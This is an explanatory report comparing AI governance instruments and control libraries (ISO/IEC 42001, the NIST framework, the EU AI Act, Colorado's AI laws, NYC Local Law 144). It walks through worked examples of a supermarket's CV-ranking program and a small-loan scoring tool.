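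The structure follows the plan-do-check-act cycle. In the planning stage, the supermarket chain decides which parts of the business and which AI systems the management system covers, sets its policy and objectives, assesses the risks and chooses controls. It then operates the controls and checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and a review by senior management. Finally, it corrects what went wrong, including the cause, and plans again. If an internal audit finds that three stores use a chatbot missing from the inventory, the chain has to add the three entries and find out why nobody reported the chatbot.

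An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives.

| Subject of the objective | Controls | What a supermarket chain that buys its AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy | 3 | Write a policy, fit it to the privacy policy, review it regularly |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Assign roles and give staff a way to report concerns |
| Resources | 5 | Record the data, software and skills each system needs |
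| Impact assessment | 4 | Assess the effects on applicants, customers and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test a program before launch, monitor it, keep logs |
| Data | 5 | Check the quality and origin of the data it uploads |
| Information for others | 4 | Explain systems to their users and report incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Keep each system to its intended use |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the provider who does what |

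The chain does not have to adopt all 38 controls, but it must write a statement of applicability that gives a reason for including or leaving out each one. A chain that develops no AI could leave out the control on documenting a system's design, but it could hardly leave out the one on intended use, which a recruiter breaks by ranking CVs with a sales tool. The chain can also add its own controls. The statement is probably the most informative document in the system for an outsider, because it shows which controls the chain decided to leave out.

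The standard requires a risk assessment, which covers what might stop the organisation from reaching its objectives, and an impact assessment, which covers what the system might do to individuals, groups and society. The harm to a wrongly rejected cashier therefore counts mainly in the impact assessment. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42005, gives guidance on the impact assessment. The company describes the system, its purpose, its data and where it will be used, then identifies the people it affects, the likely benefits and harms, possible misuse, and the measures the company will take. It must then consider the results in its risk assessment. The AI Act exempts most private employers from a fundamental rights impact assessment, so a chain that includes hiring in the scope of its ISO system takes on an assessment that European law would not require.

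### What an auditor examines

Certification is voluntary. An accredited body usually audits in two stages. The auditors first read documents such as the scope, the policy, the risk assessment method and the statement of applicability, then visit to check that the company does what it wrote. For example, if the policy requires owners to confirm their inventory entries every six months, an auditor might check ten entries and find four overdue. The company would have to correct them and explain the cause, and a serious failure would delay the certificate. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set requirements for the certification bodies.

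The auditors look at procedures and samples of records. They would check that the chain ran the bias test it had planned and acted on the result, but they would not normally rerun the test or decide what gap between two groups is acceptable. A certificate also covers only its stated scope. A chain could hold one for its bread demand forecasts but not for its hiring software, and a customer who saw the logo on its website would not know this.

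### Where the three differ

| | EU AI Act | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it |
| What it governs | Individual AI systems, and the companies that supply and use them | The process of managing risk through a system's life | The organisation and its procedures |
| How risk is decided | By whether the intended use is on a legal list | By measurement in the place where the system works | By the organisation's own risk and impact assessments |
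| Evidence that results | Technical documentation, declarations, logs, incident reports | The company's own records and test results | Statement of applicability, audit reports, certificate |

The line between binding and voluntary instruments is less sharp than in the table, because a statute can refer to a voluntary document. Texas's AI act protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. NIST can therefore change what a company must do to keep that defence by revising the profile. Colorado's 2024 act, which the state has since replaced, offered something similar.

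The difference in what each instrument governs causes more trouble in daily work. The chain may have a good company-wide policy on data quality, which helps it meet ISO/IEC 42001, but under the Act someone has to show that the particular records it uploaded to the CV-ranking program were relevant and representative. Dhiman notes that an organisation-wide control does not automatically meet a duty that applies to one system.

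### A small loan on a legal list

The instruments can also lead to different conclusions about whether a system is risky. Dhiman gives the example of credit scoring, where a lender may measure a modest risk in a system that the Act lists as high-risk. Some invented figures illustrate how far apart the two assessments can be.

A furniture shop offers customers loans of up to €600. A program scores 5,000 applicants a year and refuses 400. To find out how many refusals are mistaken, the shop lends to 100 people whom the program would have refused, and 40 repay in full. At that rate, the program would wrongly refuse 160 people a year, or 3.2% of all applicants. They can still pay at once, buy something cheaper or borrow elsewhere, and a member of staff reconsiders any refusal within a day. NIST defines risk by how likely a harm is and how serious it would be. A risk manager could fairly rate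 the program's risk as modest, since the likelihood is low and the harm is mild.

The measurement makes no difference under the Act, because the program assesses individuals' creditworthiness, which is a listed use, and profiles them, which rules out the exception for minor tasks. From December 2027 the shop will need the same human oversight, logs, notices and fundamental rights impact assessment as a bank that decides on €300,000 mortgages.

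The Act's list of high-risk uses can also leave out harmful models. It includes pricing in life and health insurance but not in car insurance. If a model doubled the car insurance premium of a care worker who drives between patients, the worker could lose their job. A careful measurement would show this harm, but the Act would still not class the model as high-risk.

Dhiman summarises the many published criticisms of this method. Critics object that legislators set the categories from the top down and hardly adjust them to evidence of actual harm. A list of purposes also fits general chatbots badly, because they have no single purpose. Critics add that providers mostly assess their own systems and can concentrate on paperwork. Raposo's complaint that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems is most convincing for cases like the sofa loan.

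The first argument for the list is certainty, since the shop can read it before buying the program and know its duties. Under a measured standard, the shop would learn them only after the trial, and a regulator might then dispute the trial. With only 100 loans, the true share of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 4% of applicants because of chance alone. The average may also hide the fact that one group, such as recent immigrants with short credit histories, makes up most of the 160.

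Another argument for the list is that it treats people equally. If duties depended on measured risk, each shop would measure its own conduct, and two shops with the same program could owe their customers different rights because one measured more optimistically. Under the list, a person who is refused credit has the same right to an explanation whichever shop refused. Measurement by each company also misses harm that builds up across companies. If ten shops use the same provider's score, each may cause only mild harm, but a customer whom the score misjudges will be refused by all ten and cannot borrow elsewhere.

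On balance, the list seems better than a test for deciding who gets notice and an explanation, which cost little per person and matter most to the people a test overlooks. It is a worse guide to how much testing and documentation a system needs. The Act partly allows for this by requiring providers to address the risks of their particular system and by letting the European Commission amend the list. A threshold, such as an exemption for loans below €1,000, could also have kept the list's certainty while removing some of the excess, although it would have given lenders a reason to split larger loans.

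### Why a certificate does not prove compliance

A provider of hiring software may answer a buyer's questions about the AI Act by sending its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is useful, since a company with working procedures is more likely to have kept the records that the law requires. But it shows that the organisation runs a sound management system, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system. An authority investigating a rejected applicant's complaint will want the software's logs, test results and instructions. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as evidence of legal compliance a category error, and warns that the error can create liability.

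ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act also treat acceptable risk differently. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company sets its own risk criteria, within limits an auditor will accept. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights regardless of the company's objectives. A buyer should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and statement of applicability, and separately for the AI system's documentation and declaration of conformity.

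Under European law, a voluntary standard can count as legal evidence if it becomes a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard for a particular law. After they publish it, the Commission reviews its substance and decides whether it reflects the law accurately, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the EU's Official Journal cites the standard. A system that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence to the contrary. The presumption depends on the citation, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by scientists at the Commission's Joint Research Centre. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such citation for the AI Act. A cited standard is still voluntary. A company may show compliance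 by another technical route, as the European Commission explains, but it has to make the case itself.

### Late standards

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the EU published the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. According to slides from the Council of the EU, the Commission adopted a new request in the second quarter of 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were then due to start. The first mature drafts were ready only in late 2025. Part of the delay, then, came from starting work on the standards while the text of the Act was still changing. European standards also need agreement among national bodies, which is slow on a subject where engineering practice is unsettled and the law concerns fundamental rights as well as product safety.

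In October 2025 the standards bodies took an emergency measure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If the public consultation on a draft is positive, the draft can skip the final vote, and comments from the consultation are left for the next version. This saves time, but a first version may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out, and a company that follows it could still benefit from the presumption.

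One standard for the Act is now complete: EN 18286, which covers quality management systems for organisations that provide AI systems. The standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. Five days later the Commission announced that the Official Journal had cited it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión de*. Dhiman's article, written before then, treats the legal link between standards and the Act as still to come, but that link now exists for quality management.

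CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect in claiming that it "changes everything". The standard mainly helps providers meet Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires a quality management system covering matters such as documentation and control throughout a system's life. Compliance with it does not show that a given program is accurate or treats applicants fairly. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed the drafts, including those on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, bias, data quality and cybersecurity. By then, the joint European committee had published 18 documents and was working on another 35.

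These standards give a company that only uses AI no presumption of conformity for its own duties, such as informing applicants and assigning competent reviewers, but the company benefits indirectly. Once the standards on oversight and logging are finished, a supermarket chain can write them into its contracts and expect instructions in a common form. Until then, it can ask whether a provider follows EN 18286 and how the provider covers the subjects whose standards are still in draft.

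There is also an argument over who writes these texts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work more openly. Technical standards can have political effects. The one on bias, for example, will influence what providers measure and therefore which unequal results anyone notices. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a related argument in 2024, holding in a toy safety case that the public had an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

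### OECD principles and other control sets

Company policies also refer to other documents, such as the AI principles adopted in 2019 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. The principles cover well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, security and accountability. They contain no controls, so a company cannot strictly be audited against them. Their main contribution is a shared vocabulary. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from the OECD's, and Dhiman notes that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI also follow the OECD definition. A company that uses the OECD definition for its AI inventory is less likely to leave out a system that a law covers.

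ISO/IEC 23894 gives more detailed guidance on AI risk for companies that find the risk clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 too brief. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, an American type of audit report on a service provider's controls, cover security, which many buyers already check before they sign a contract. They show how a provider protects applicants' CVs, but not how it ranks them. NIST has been drafting AI versions of its security guidance, including "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to AI systems. These address dangers such as attackers tampering with a model or its data.

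The Secure Controls Framework is broader, with one catalogue that its publisher has matched to more than 200 laws, regulations and frameworks. A company that already uses it for security can add AI without a second catalogue. The publisher emphasises data quality, access, suppliers, incidents and monitoring. A company that covers these areas still has to decide for itself what counts as a fair ranking of job applicants.

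## One set of controls for many rules

Catalogues such as the Secure Controls Framework come from information security, where a card network, a hospital client and a government buyer may all ask a company who can log in to its systems. The company sets up its logins once and shows all three the same evidence. Several researchers and consultancies have proposed doing this for AI. A company would keep a control library, a single list that links each control to every rule and risk it addresses, instead of running separate projects for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and each American state.

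### How a control library works

The company first splits the rules into separate requirements, because one sentence of a statute often contains several. Colorado's new law, for example, sets four for the letter to a rejected applicant: a deadline, a description of the program's role, instructions for asking for more information, and an explanation of rights. Someone can check each one separately.

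The company then links each requirement to the one or more controls needed to meet it. A single control, such as a standard rejection letter, could meet all four. Recording the program's version helps the company answer an applicant who asks which version assessed them, and it also helps engineers trace a fault.

Controls in a library are general, such as "keep records of automated decisions". Before staff can carry one out, the company has to set it, by deciding which records to keep, for how long and in whose care. Where several rules apply, the usual advice is to choose the strictest setting. Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal (2026), in *UGAF-ITS*, give that advice an exact meaning. Rule A is stricter than rule B if every way of complying with A also complies with B, but some ways of complying with B break A. If S(A) is the set of practices that satisfy A, then:

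**A is stricter than B when S(A) is a proper subset of S(B)**

A rule to keep logs for three years is stricter than a rule to keep them for six months, so a company that keeps them for three years satisfies both. Often neither rule is stricter. A duty to notify applicants beforehand and a duty to explain rejections afterwards have little to do with each other, so the company has to do both. Two rules can also contradict each other, as when one requires a company to keep CVs for at least three years and another requires it to delete them after one. Butt and colleagues' procedure has no step for this case. The company then needs different settings in different places, or somebody has to choose which rule to follow.

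Finally, the company keeps one record as evidence for all the rules. A note of a human review that gives the reviewer's name, the date, the documents they read and their reasons could go to the Colorado attorney general, an ISO auditor or an applicant's lawyer. Sharing controls is also risky because one mistake can break several rules at once. If every country's job page links to the same notice and the link fails, the company is in breach in every country.

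### The Unified Control Framework

*The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) presents 42 controls for companies that develop or use AI, and links them to a list of risks and to a list of legal requirements in simplified language. All three authors worked at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software.

The risk list groups 50 scenarios into 15 types. The fairness type, for example, covers systems that repeat stereotypes, perform worse for some groups or are harder for some people to use. Other scenarios range from dependence on a single vendor to an AI system that pursues goals of its own. For each use of AI, the company picks the scenarios and laws that apply, then follows the links to get a list of controls.

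One control is fairness testing before launch. A company hiring in New York City would adapt it to include the calculation of unequal results that the city's Local Law 144 requires. Each control also comes with general guidance. The guidance on access to AI systems lists five actions, from writing a policy to regularly reviewing permissions, along with the documents that would prove the company had done them and the staff who should be involved.

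Eisenberg and colleagues built the risk list from three existing ones, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), NIST and IBM. They found that academic lists tended to leave out companies' practical problems, such as reliance on suppliers, while industry lists had little on harm to society. They then wrote at least one control for every risk, more than 100 in all. Many overlapped because the same testing, documentation or monitoring reduces several risks, so they merged the full set into 41. Each control addressed 4.1 scenarios on average. The broadest, having testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, addressed eight.

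Much of this work relied on language models. Anthropic's Claude grouped and scored the risk descriptions, and Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the guidance. People reviewed the results, with one to three checking the guidance for each control in the Unified Control Framework. The review mattered because even newer models make mistakes. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) used newer models to extract controls from documents, the models missed some controls, merged others and occasionally invented new ones.

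Eisenberg and colleagues interviewed their own co-workers at an AI governance company, six about the risk list and seven about the guidance, and they acknowledge that they did not systematically survey practitioners in other companies. They also argue that software could speed up the framework's adoption, and Credo AI sells that kind of software. The library may still be sound, and anyone can check the published controls, but people who work for a seller of governance software may not notice which controls an ordinary employer would find impractical.

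The other limits they admit are more serious. They did not measure how much any control reduces risk, so a company cannot tell which to adopt first. A single control, such as protecting personal data, can cover a whole department's work. The framework gives only one way to meet each requirement, and no independent assessor has checked whether a company that follows it complies with the law. None of the 42 controls is an inventory of the AI a company uses. The framework starts from a use of AI that the company already knows about, so following it would not reveal that the recruiter ranks CVs with a sales tool.

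Eisenberg and colleagues tested the library against Colorado's 2024 AI act and report that it covered 13 of 14 requirements. It missed the duty to report discrimination that a company discovered, so they added a 42nd control, for responding to incidents. The figure of 14 seems to be a mistake, and the result was probably 11 of 12. Their description of the method gives 12 requirements, and the appendix also lists 12, eight for deployers and four for providers. One requirement, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, appears on both lists.

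The appendix links the 12 requirements to only ten of the 42 controls, so the test did not use about three-quarters of the library. Its short summaries can also leave out legal requirements. The 2024 act required companies to give the main reasons for an adverse decision and a chance to correct wrong data. The appendix reduces this to an opportunity to appeal, which it links to a control for handling complaints and requests but not to the control that produces explanations. A company that followed the table literally could have had a form for requesting reasons without a way to find them.

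### Colorado's repeal as a test

Eisenberg and colleagues expected laws to change. They argued that companies could invest in controls now, "confident that their efforts won't be wasted". Fourteen months after they published the framework, Colorado repealed the law they had used to test it. For a company that uses AI but does not supply it, the comparison looks like this:

| Deployer's duty in the 2024 act | Controls linked to it | Under the law that starts in January 2027 |
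|---|---|---|
| Risk management programme | Risk management system; performance testing; fairness testing | No legal basis |
| Impact assessment | Societal impact assessment | No legal basis |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Fairness monitoring | No legal basis |
| Notice before a decision | Disclosure of AI use | Survives, with new wording |
| Appeal after an adverse decision | User rights and recourse | Survives, with a new letter, deadline and standard of review |
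| Public statement about systems | Document sharing | No legal basis |
| Report of discovered discrimination | Incident response | No legal basis |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Disclosure of AI use | Not in this law; Colorado has a separate act on conversational AI |

Seven of the nine controls have lost their basis in Colorado's AI law, and the other two need resetting.

The new law also calls for controls that the appendix never linked to Colorado. Companies have to keep records for three years, which requires the control on logging. The people who review rejections must be trained and know the main factors behind the program's output, which requires the controls on staff training, human oversight and explanations. The library already had all of these, so the change does not require a 43rd control.

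Providers' duties changed less. They must still give deployers documentation, and the Colorado General Assembly now requires them to announce significant updates within a reasonable time. They can do this through public release notes if they also alert each deployer directly. Such an alert would have helped the lender whose credit tool changed overnight.

The controls therefore outlasted the law, as Eisenberg and colleagues predicted, but most of the links and settings did not. A company with a linked library could have found the seven affected controls within an afternoon, whereas one with a separate Colorado manual would have had to reread the manual. The danger is that a company that chose its controls only to satisfy Colorado's AI act could now follow the same links and stop testing for bias.

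The company still has good reasons to test for fairness. Federal discrimination law has not changed, and the library links fairness testing to the risk that a system performs worse for some groups. The company should therefore list every reason for each control and drop a control only when no reason remains. It can drop the public statement, for example, because the only reason for it was a law that has been repealed.

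The settings for January are not final either. The state's interim draft of the detailed rules dates from 6 October. Crenshaw complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had not published an estimate of what compliance would cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay the law's start. A company can reasonably set its controls to the draft, record the draft's date beside each setting and recheck them when the final rules appear.

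### Keeping the risk verdicts apart

A control library has to handle changes in legal duties, as in Colorado, and conflicts between instruments that apply to the same system at the same time. Dhiman's Unified AI Governance Taxonomy mainly addresses the conflicts. It covers ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act, and sorts their contents in two ways.

The taxonomy's five layers are points on which to compare the instruments: the purpose of each one, what it governs, how it decides what is risky, which controls it asks for and what evidence it produces. The controls themselves fall into eight domains:

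- accountability and organisation;
- risk and impact assessment;
- data quality;
- transparency, documents and records;
- human oversight;
- accuracy, robustness and security;
- monitoring after launch;
- suppliers and general-purpose AI.

Dhiman expects these domains to last while deadlines and legal lists change. Colorado's repeal mildly supports this, because the new duties fit under transparency and human oversight, and the risk assessment domain just has less in it.

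The layers are linked. For example, the aim of preventing discrimination leads to a company fairness policy, then to a way of measuring bias, then to the AI Act's article on data, and then to a written bias evaluation. Managers can follow these links to see what they need to do, and auditors can trace a test back to the reason for it.

The taxonomy's most useful rule is to record the risk rating under each instrument separately. If the furniture shop scored its small loans 5 out of 5 for legal risk and 2 for measured risk, averaging the scores would give a medium risk. That average would be meaningless, because the legal duties do not shrink when the measured harm is small. Likewise, a car insurance model that could lead to care workers losing their jobs should keep its high measured risk score even though the Act does not list it.

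The rule prevents a mistake but does not settle how to handle the disagreement. Presumably the law sets the minimum requirements, and a worse measured result adds to them. The shop still has to decide how much extra testing a modest risk deserves and who can refuse a launch that is legal but harmful.

Dhiman suggests that a company first list and classify its systems, then build reusable sets of controls, then design the evidence, and keep revising all of it. In an example about software that sorts medical scans by urgency, a risk exercise produces one document that serves the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO's impact assessment.

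The taxonomy's table of domains could mislead companies that only use AI, however. Most of the AI Act articles in it, such as those on risk management, data and technical documentation, apply to providers. The deployer's duties in Article 26 barely appear. A supermarket that worked through the table could prepare technical documentation that only its software supplier has to produce, and overlook its own duty to tell applicants about the program. Dhiman acknowledges that no company has tested the taxonomy, and proposes a trial to count the duplicate controls it removes and the gaps it finds.

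### Twelve controls for transport systems

UGAF-ITS has the fewest controls of the libraries here and the most precise explanation of how that number was reached. It is for AI in road transport, where a carmaker, a roadside equipment firm and a cloud operator may each run part of one system. Butt and colleagues merged 154 obligations from the same three instruments (55 from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the AI Act and 62 from NIST) into 12 controls.

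For each pair of obligations, they asked whether both require the same action on the same thing, whether one document would prove both, and whether one is stricter than the other. Obligations that don't require the same action on the same thing stay separate. All three instruments have rules about data, for instance, but checking that data are complete is a different action from looking for unfair bias in them. Data therefore gets two controls, although one report can provide the evidence for both. On human oversight, they found that neither the AI Act nor ISO/IEC 42001 was stricter overall, so the controls include the requirements of both.

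In a full system, the merged set needs 20 documents instead of 37, a reduction of 45.9%. Butt and colleagues drew up the list of 37 by judging what a company with three separate programmes would write. They calculate that the reduction would be 39.4% if the true number were 33, and 51.2% if it were 41. They tested four invented transport systems, and no operator reviewed the descriptions.

They also report that the controls cover 91.7% of the obligations on average. For the AI Act the figure is 91.9%, or 34 of 37. They started from about 45 obligations but excluded eight on certification bodies, market surveillance and product marking. With those included, coverage is about 76%. Excluding them is defensible because an engineering control cannot satisfy them, but the company still has to deal with any that apply to it.

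The choice of 12 controls is partly a matter of taste. Butt and colleagues also tried grouping the obligations into 36 controls and into eight. With 36, each control serves only one instrument. With eight, every structural measure they report is at least as good as with 12. They prefer 12 because some controls that the set of eight merges involve different people at different times. For example, designing a way for drivers to override a system is separate work from making sure the override functions on the road.

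Butt and colleagues' software found no broken links between obligations, controls and documents, but this shows only that the links are consistent with one another. The catalogue traces human oversight to controls A.15.1 to A.15.4 in ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard's list of controls ends at A.10. A company that gave the catalogue to a certification auditor would have to explain the error. The team has not yet had outsiders repeat its sorting of the obligations, but it plans to ask two practitioners to sort a sample of 30.

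Their most transferable idea is to record four separate facts about every control: where the software runs, where the evidence is produced, who can change the system, and who is legally responsible for it. When a supermarket uses a CV-ranking program, the software and the logs are usually on the provider's servers. The recruiters can change some settings and the provider can change the model, but the supermarket is legally responsible to the applicants. A control that only requires logs to be kept leaves out these details. If the supermarket records all four facts, it can see that it needs a contract term to get the logs.

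Butt and colleagues report that AEGIS, another library, from the analyst firm Forrester, has 39 controls. Robles and Mallinson reviewed more than 100 existing frameworks and drew a Unified AI Governance Framework from them, which Butt and colleagues describe as entirely theoretical, with no software, no application to a particular field and no measurements. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* lists 48 controls, including kill switches and ways to return to an earlier version of a system, and notes that the number grows as the research advances. A company cannot judge which library is the most complete from the totals of 12, 39, 42 and 48, because a single control in one library may be split into five in another.

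### One CV-ranking program in three cities

Suppose a supermarket chain uses the same program to rank applicants for cashier jobs in New York, Denver and Dublin. Three AI-specific laws apply: New York City's Local Law 144, Colorado's new act and, from December 2027, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A library for this program could have nine controls.

| Control | New York | Denver | Dublin |
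|---|---|---|---|
| Tell applicants about the program | Ten business days ahead | Before use | Yes; workers' representatives too |
| Tell them what data it uses | Types, source and retention policy | On request, after a rejection | – |
| Explain a rejection | – | Within 30 days | On request |
| Train people who can overrule the program | – | For reviews that applicants request | Throughout its use |
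| Keep records | – | Three years | Logs for at least six months |
| Have an independent auditor test for bias | Every year, with a published summary | – | – |
| Let applicants correct wrong data | – | Yes | – |
| Follow the provider's instructions and check uploaded data | – | – | Yes |
| Monitor the program and report serious incidents | – | – | Yes |

Only the notice to applicants appears in all three laws. Four controls appear in two laws and the other four in one. The table has 15 duties, so nine controls replace 15 separate tasks, 40% fewer. Other laws also matter where the table has empty cells. In Dublin, the GDPR already requires the chain to tell applicants how it uses their data and to correct errors, which brings the total to 17 duties for the same nine controls. In all three cities, general discrimination law gives the chain a reason to test for bias.

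The chain can handle three of the five shared controls the same way everywhere. It can publish one notice at least ten business days before it uses the program, listing the qualities the program assesses and linking to further details. Colorado also requires the notice to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English, which would do no harm elsewhere. One web page can describe the data, the version and the provider. A single rejection letter could meet the rules in both Denver and Dublin if it went to everyone and gave the main elements of the decision.

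The strictest setting isn't always worth the extra work, though. Suppose the chain rejects 2,000 applicants a year in Denver and 1,000 in Dublin, and 3% of those in Dublin ask for an explanation. The chain would send 2,030 letters under separate settings and 3,000 under the common one. The AI Act doesn't require the 970 extra letters. Sending them is an easy courtesy if software can fill in accurate reasons, but if a recruiter has to work them out, the chain might do better to spend the time reviewing rejections.

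The same trained staff can overrule the program in Denver and Dublin, but they work at different moments. In Denver they reopen a decision when an applicant asks, and in Dublin they also have to watch how the program behaves in general. Other matters resist merging altogether:

- Whether each law applies depends on a different test. Suppose the program's score counts for 30% of the decision, work experience for 30% and an interview for 40%. New York's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it override other conclusions, so the law does not apply. In Denver 30% is more than a trivial factor, so the act applies if the score affects the outcome. In Dublin the program is on the high-risk list whatever its weight.
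- New York's audit compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The chain can't simply repeat it in Dublin, because European law allows it to use ethnicity data for correcting bias only under strict conditions, and an outside auditor probably could not see the raw data.
- The chain has to keep records for three years in Denver. Keeping an Irish applicant's CV for three years merely because Colorado requires it would be hard to justify under the GDPR, which requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need.
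- A serious fault in Dublin goes to the provider and the market surveillance authority. Colorado's new law has no such report, so the chain can investigate with one procedure but needs a separate list of people to inform in each place.

The inventory should therefore have one entry for the program that lists it as outside the law in New York, covered in Denver and high-risk in Dublin, as Dhiman's rule suggests. If the entry just said "high-risk", nobody would notice when the program's legal status changed in one city. For example, if the New York branch later stops interviewing and lets the score count for 60% of the decision, the status there changes and the chain needs an audit before it continues.

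For each rejected applicant, the chain could keep one short record with the program's version, the score, the other criteria, the person who decided and their reasons. It can use this record for the letter in Denver and for an explanation in Dublin. The New York auditor needs every applicant's outcome, sex and ethnicity, so the audit data should stay in a separate file that recruiters cannot open.

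### What the existing frameworks lack

Companies can already choose from several unified frameworks and a great many lists of controls, though calls for a unified framework often imply that none exists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative extracted 831 measures from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including the Unified Control Framework. It found that each document had its own jargon and gaps. Most focused on organisations that develop or deploy the most advanced AI, and the initiative called for more work on what corporate buyers and users could do. Another general list would therefore add little, but a short one for companies that use AI would help.

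None of these frameworks has much legal standing. No regulator has agreed to treat a company that follows the 42 controls, or the 12, as complying with the law. Europe gives that benefit only to companies that follow harmonised standards, and Colorado's defence for companies that followed a recognised framework ended with the repeal. A unified framework may still help a company comply, but the company has to prove compliance with each law separately.

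There is also little sign of how many companies use these frameworks. Eisenberg and colleagues announce case studies from industry, but the only test they report is the Colorado mapping. Neither Dhiman nor Butt and colleagues report on a company using theirs. This may change, since all three frameworks are recent and Credo AI has customers to offer its framework to. For now, a manager who adopts one cannot ask a similar company how much work it took.

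The lack of measured results is a deeper problem. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, examined nine earlier reviews of the research and found that few described governance mechanisms a company could put into practice, and that researchers had tested little of what they recommended. The best figures for a unified framework are the document counts by Butt and colleagues, which don't show whether fewer people were wrongly rejected. A useful trial would have some departments adopt a library while others kept their separate reviews, then compare after a year the hours spent, the faults each group found and how many bad decisions it corrected. Dhiman's proposed trial would measure duplicated work and gaps, but not whether applicants or borrowers were better off.

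A control library cannot settle conflicts of value either. The strictness rule works when meeting one requirement also meets the other, which is seldom true of two reasonable ideas of fairness. A lender, for example, usually has to choose between flags that are equally reliable across groups and equal rates of wrongful refusal. A control that only requires a "test for fairness" accepts either measure, so the lender could pass it without realizing that it had made a choice.

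UGAF-ITS comes closest to a remedy. When obligations in two legal texts conflict, Butt and colleagues write a short note of which one prevailed, how far the decision reaches and why. A company could write the same kind of note when it chooses between two measures of fairness, adding who made the decision and which group does worse as a result. The ethics committee, and whoever takes over the credit tool next year, could then question that specific decision.

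## How companies and regulators check that controls work

A written control is only useful if somebody checks it later. They can check whether the control exists, whether people carry it out, and whether it reduces harm. A company can pass the first two checks and still fail the third.

Suppose a lender requires a loan officer to read every refusal its credit tool issues to applicants with a short credit history. The procedure is in writing and has a named owner, so the control exists. Over a year the tool refuses 500 such people, and officers sign a review for 480 of them, so they carry out the control 96% of the time. They overturn two refusals. An outside expert then rereads 100 of the 478 refusals that the officers upheld and finds 10 that were wrong. At that rate about 48 of the 478 were wrong, so the officers caught two of roughly 50 errors.

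Three kinds of checker might look at this control, and they would learn different things about it.

| Check | Does the control exist? | Do people carry it out? | Does it reduce harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes | Yes, from samples | Only if the audit plan covers results |
| Certification | Yes, within the certificate's scope | Yes, from small samples | No |
| Regulator's inspection | Yes, if the law requires the control | Yes, for the company or complaint in question | Sometimes in a single case, rarely in general |

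Internal auditors have the best access. They can pull 40 of the 480 reviews, see how long each officer had the file open, and commission the rereading that exposed the problem. But they measure harm only if the board's audit committee wants them to. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check only that the reviews were signed, because certification covers procedures, not the quality of decisions. Inspectors can demand records and impose fines, which makes their findings harder to ignore. But they check whether the company met a legal duty, so if the duty is only to write a document, even a thorough inspection reveals little about harm.

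### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how much these answers can differ, because researchers and state auditors have both examined how it works. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. It covers jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies located in the city.

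The law covers a tool only if its output carries the most weight in the decision or overrides other conclusions. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, explains that the law applies to screening at any stage of hiring. It does not apply to searching a database for people to invite to apply, because they are not yet applicants. DCWP's training slides give an example of a tool that overrides people, in which staff choose ten applicants to interview and software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

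Under the rules that the city issued in 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has three main duties:

- **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have helped to build or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors.
- **Publication.** The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on the jobs pages of its website. The summary gives the date, the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown.
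- **Notice.** The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days ahead, that it uses the tool and which qualities the tool assesses. Someone from New Jersey who applies for the same job in Manhattan is not entitled to this notice.

The notice must also explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, such as disability law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) overstates this as a right to opt out. An employer must offer an alternative only where another law requires one. The vendor can arrange an audit of its own product, but the employer is responsible for making sure that one took place.

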